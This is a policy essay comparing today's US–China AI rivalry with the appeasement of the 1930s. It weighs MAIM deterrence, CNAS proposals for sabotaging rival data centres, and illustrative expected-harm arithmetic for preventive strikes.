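Oscar Delaney, who wrote IAPS's review of the debate, splits MAIM into three predictions, with China as the country that feels threatened. He sees a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to bring down its government or end its status as a great power. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If the attacks succeed, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that all three predictions hold. The figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can find every step of the argument more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

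The objection closest to the history of the 1930s concerns red lines. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence by gradually adding chips and enlarging training runs, so its rival never faces an obvious day to act. Delaney replies that uncertainty can itself deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down a drone, but it would probably send more drones if it knew that no incursion would. Delaney also argues that a threatened country can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks and escalating. This works only if the victim notices the small attacks and knows who made them.

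Americans might also think that China was bluffing. Delaney notes that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. Truman's government wrongly took China's warning over Korea in 1950 for a bluff. China might also not act in time. Many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and if they are wrong, China could notice the danger late. It might also decide that attacking targets on American soil was more dangerous than trying to catch up.

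A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post discussing the proposal, complained that the paper presented what its authors wanted as inevitable and "tried too hard to make some kind of self-fulfilling prophecy". The complaint is partly justified, because a government that keeps reading that its rivals will sabotage its data centres has a reason to prepare to sabotage theirs.

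*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller think the danger comes from the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, so that rivals gain less by launching one. Resilient data centres remove a frightened government's temptation to strike in a crisis, but they also make racing safer and leave nobody able to stop the race by force. The better policy depends on whether a race or a war would be worse.

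### What CNAS proposed

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States should do if China is about to get ahead. The paper, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. It recommends that the government rehearse when and how it might step in to keep China from building AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. It also recommends diplomatic talks with China about AGI, but it does not recommend an attack.

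Stokes does discuss attacks elsewhere in the report. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as saying that a country that had fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also writes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but adds that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations with China. A week after the report came out, he told an online audience that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

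Foreign news reports made the proposal sound firmer than it was. The headline of WinFuture's German article *Irrer Vorschlag* ("Crazy proposal", 2026) said that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. According to WinFuture, Chinese state media compared the idea to terrorism. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026), under the headline "Reckless in the extreme", conceded that a think tank's report was not a government decision, but said that discussing strikes in public poisoned the atmosphere. Americans had similarly made the wording of China's 2017 plan sound firmer than it was.

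According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler have also argued that Trump should talk to Xi Jinping about preventing accidents with military AI. A Chinese analyst who had read only about the bombs would misjudge Stokes. But the analyst would have good reason to pay more attention to his work than to a slogan about winning, because he discusses particular targets and methods and has named the agencies that should start preparing.

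Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Attacking Chinese or American ones would be a much larger step, because most of them are inside the two countries' borders. The Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* says this location protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. The arms analyst William Hartung warned that strikes on China could start a war between two nuclear powers, and called it reckless to attack data centres because of what someone might do with them later.

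### A comparison that few people make aloud

Explicit comparisons between AI policy and Munich are rare, or at least hard to find. Hendrycks and colleagues draw their historical examples from the Cold War, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one among companies and one between superpowers. He has written about how plainly Hitler stated his aims, but this description is closer to the arms race before 1914 than to appeasement.

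People use the reasoning associated with Munich more often than they mention Munich, because they use it whenever they treat a declaration of leadership as a plan of aggression. In July 2026 Xi gave a speech presenting China as the leader of a new global order in AI. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says that with this speech China "just declared its intentions to dominate the United States in the AI race". A country that wants to lead a global order may well want to dominate its main rival, but the second aim does not follow from the first. CSIS still draws a moderate policy from this reading. It ran an exercise with members of Congress, in which an AI agent played Beijing, to learn how to improve American cyber defences.

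Distrust of agreements has a similar history. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) begins by attributing heavy investment in AI by the United States, China and others to its potential to make a state much more powerful. Eden also doubted agreements with Germany in March 1936, but he was writing about Hitler, who had broken a treaty the day before.

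US chip sales to China are probably not appeasement, although they are the most obvious candidate for the label. The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chamberlain gave up the Sudetenland to avoid a war, while the United States sells chips for money and, as Nvidia argues, to keep other countries using American technology. In *What Happens to the Microchips Sold to China?*, Applebaum (2026) does not call the policy appeasement and criticises it mainly for conflicts of interest and possible corruption.

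Munich does offer one useful parallel for chips, because the British Cabinet gave up the Sudetenland without working out how much this would strengthen Germany. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS have a similar worry about the H200 sales, which they argue threaten one of America's main advantages over China in AI. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, thinks refusing to sell chips strengthens China instead, because it pushes Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so builds the rival Washington fears. This is a disagreement about industrial economics, and neither Munich nor China's declarations can settle it.

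### Germany and the two AI powers compared

Germany by March 1939 differs from both AI powers in most of the ways that bear on a decision to threaten or attack.

| | Germany, 1933–39 | China and AI | United States and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | To take other peoples' land | To reach a world-leading level by 2030 | "Global dominance" |
| Broken pledges | Locarno and the assurances of September 1938 | None on superintelligence, because no agreement exists | None on superintelligence, for the same reason |
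| Visible preparation | Conscription, fortifications, then occupation | Wide adoption of AI, with a shortage of advanced chips | The largest build-up of computing capacity in the world |
| Other motives for the words | Authority over the Nazi party | Budgets and influence within the bureaucracy | Contracts, exports and lighter regulation |
| Time left to respond | Six and a half years from Hitler's taking office to war | Unknown, possibly months once AI research is automated | Unknown, for the same reason |
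| Cost of a false alarm | War with a state that had no nuclear weapons | Possible nuclear war | Possible nuclear war |

The largest difference between the two cases is in the declared aims. Germany could gain Polish land only by taking it from Poles. A country can lead in AI by making better products, which costs its competitors sales rather than territory. The difference is smaller if superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, because other countries might then lose their independence too. But in that case the danger comes from what the technology can do, and a country that had never boasted about winning would be just as dangerous.

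The record of pledges is less reassuring than the table suggests, because both governments have given their rivals reasons for distrust outside AI. Xi said in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea, and China then put missiles on some of them. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the missile defence treaty that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their model, although it gave the notice that the treaty required. Neither case is much like Germany's seizure of Prague, but each government can cite the other's action as a reason to doubt its pledges.

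AI has no equivalent of the demilitarised Rhineland, where France could point to a clear breach of a treaty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, explain that one would be hard to create because civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking a limit would require intrusive access to a country's commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would at least make military systems recognisable. If governments managed this, a breach would be much better evidence than any speech. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI, which might be a place to begin.

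American preparation is easy to see. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, or 2 per cent of the country's economic output. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent. In May 2025 the United States had nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters. Most of the money comes from companies that expect customers, but a Chinese planner would have to consider what else the clusters could be used for.

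People who interpret a rival's words have motives too. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia’s China Contradiction Versus the National-Security Oligarchy*, argues that American security officials hope AI will give the country an advantage over China and that rich technology owners will give the officials political support. Chow is a critic of the rivalry, and officials can benefit from a threat that is real, but his argument is still a reason to ask for the evidence behind an alarming translation.

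### A lead that nobody could reverse

The best argument for acting early is that a mistake about superintelligence might be impossible to correct. Britain and France misjudged Hitler, but the Allies still defeated Germany by 1945, after tens of millions of deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues think an automated research programme could quickly extend a small lead and make it last for years or indefinitely. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors among the Aztecs. If they are right, a government that waits for its rival to commit open aggression, as Germany did when it occupied Prague, will act too late.

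A government that believes the first mover in AI wins permanently has reason to race, as well as to sabotage anyone else who does. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that proposed the new Manhattan Project, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover".

James Fearon, the theorist of costly signals, disputes that a victory could be permanent in another chapter of the collection edited for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that AGI will not let a country safely destroy another's nuclear forces in a first strike or block every missile launched in reply. The defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and the attacker cannot test its plan in realistic conditions. Delaney adds that even an attack that disabled most of an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads. Fearon's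 argument is persuasive for AI about as capable as people, but less certain for a system far beyond human ability, because nobody knows what such a system could invent.

If Fearon is right, an attack to prevent AI dominance would risk nuclear war over something that was not going to happen. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that the attack might still happen, because governments act on what they believe. Leaders who wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise their nuclear weapons could still strike first.

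The argument from irreversibility also applies to both sides. If the United States adopted the rule that a country may attack a rival's AI project when the rival has declared that it wants to dominate AI and has the means to try, China could apply the same rule to the United States. Chinese officials could cite the first line of the American AI plan, American spending on data centres and a think tank's discussion of bombing Chinese data centres. The United States has more chips than China and has used stronger language, so Beijing would have the better case under this rule. Delaney treats China as the attacker but notes that the countries could switch roles.

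Chinese officials do not accept, and have no way to check, the claim that the United States would use a lead responsibly and the Chinese Communist Party would not. The claim therefore cannot be part of a deterrent rule that both sides understand, even though Americans might make it and many people outside the United States would agree. Delaney considers whether the United States could reassure Chinese officials by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new AI that lacked this safeguard. He doubts that the US government would accept such strict limits. Almost any weaker promise would lack credibility, because a country with a decisive advantage could ignore it.

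The case for early action therefore supports MAIM better than it supports an American or Chinese right to attack, because MAIM at least applies the same rule to everyone. Its weakness is that each government decides for itself when a rival's project has become an unacceptable risk, as Eden did about Nasser.

### Three statements

In 2017 China said it wanted its AI to be at a world-leading level by 2030. Harmless governments often announce such goals. In 2021 Britain published a plan to become a "global AI superpower", and nobody proposed sabotaging British AI projects. Such a statement should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of danger.

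Alarming accounts of the plan sometimes depend on errors. Herman, a historian at the Hudson Institute, writes that Xi has set aside $150 billion of government money for AI. At the 2017 exchange rate, this is almost exactly the plan's target for the size of the core AI industry in 2030, so he seems to have mistaken the industry's expected output for a government budget.

China's stated goal is a reason to watch its progress in AI. Other evidence, such as its military use of AI and its ability to make chips, is a reason to prepare as well, and would be even if the State Council had never published a plan. CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, which would be useful whatever China intended. The goal does not justify a warning, because there is no particular step for the warning to forbid, and no government would take seriously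 a demand that it not be good at AI.

**American talk of dominance.** The American declarations look worse from Beijing than China's do from Washington. "Dominance" is a more hostile word than "leading", and the United States has most of the world's computing capacity. But the AI plan's main aim was to get other countries to buy American technology. Mark Beall told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that the United States was in two AI races with China, only one of which was for commercial dominance (Beall 2025).

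China would be right to watch the United States closely and to prepare, for example by protecting its nuclear command systems from cyberattack. It could also reasonably warn the United States privately against a specific step, such as starting a secret government project to build superintelligence or trying to interfere with those command systems. American talk of dominance would not by itself justify sabotage. American companies would build data centres even if the United States had never mentioned dominance, and a Chinese attack would probably persuade Americans that they had been right to race.

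No state has announced that it is building superintelligence and will use it to disable other countries' nuclear weapons. If a nuclear-armed government did, its statement would be much closer to *Mein Kampf* than any of the real declarations about AI are, because it would describe something to be done to other countries against their will.

A government with this plan would also normally hide it, since announcing it would invite sabotage before the project was finished. A government that announced it anyway might be bluffing to win concessions or boasting to a domestic audience. It might also believe that nobody could still stop it, and that possibility should worry its rivals most. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise that posed a milder version of this problem. Participants had to judge the claims behind a Chinese "moonshot" for AGI and advise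 a simulated national security adviser.

Sincerity would be only the first part of that judgement. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the announcement is sincere. If it is, there is a 25 per cent chance that the state will reach superintelligence well ahead of everyone else, and if it does, a 20 per cent chance that the lead will let the state disarm a nuclear power. The chance of being disarmed is then 4 per cent. Being certain that the announcement is sincere would raise this only to 5 per cent.

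Suppose that being disarmed and fighting a nuclear war would each do 100 units of harm, and that bombing the data centres would prevent 70 per cent of the harm of being disarmed but carry a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the chance of being disarmed is 4 per cent, the attack would prevent 2.8 units of expected harm and cause 10. Now suppose spies learn that the project is succeeding and has found a way to track submarines and mobile launchers. The first finding raises the second probability to 70 per cent, and the other raises the third to 50 per cent. The chance of being disarmed becomes 28 per cent, and the attack would prevent 19.6 units. It would then pass the test, provided the risk of nuclear war had not risen too.

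These invented numbers depend heavily on how bad one thinks permanent subjugation would be. Someone who considers it ten times worse than a nuclear war would bomb the data centres at 4 per cent. People may therefore agree about the speaker's honesty and the state of the technology, but reach opposite conclusions about such an announcement because they disagree about whether a subjugated country would ever recover.

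An announcement that an AI project seeks supremacy would justify watching it, preparing and making a public deterrent threat, but not attacking without good evidence about the project's capabilities. A government might get that evidence only when an attack could no longer succeed. The usual answer is covert sabotage, which is less likely than bombing to start a war but may fail without anyone noticing.

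A warning is more useful if it comes with a demand that the state could easily meet if it had only been boasting. A rival could, for example, ask it to admit inspectors to its largest data centres and pause a named training run. The Locarno powers tested Germany in this way when they asked it to stop fortifying the Rhineland, but they had not decided what to do if it refused.
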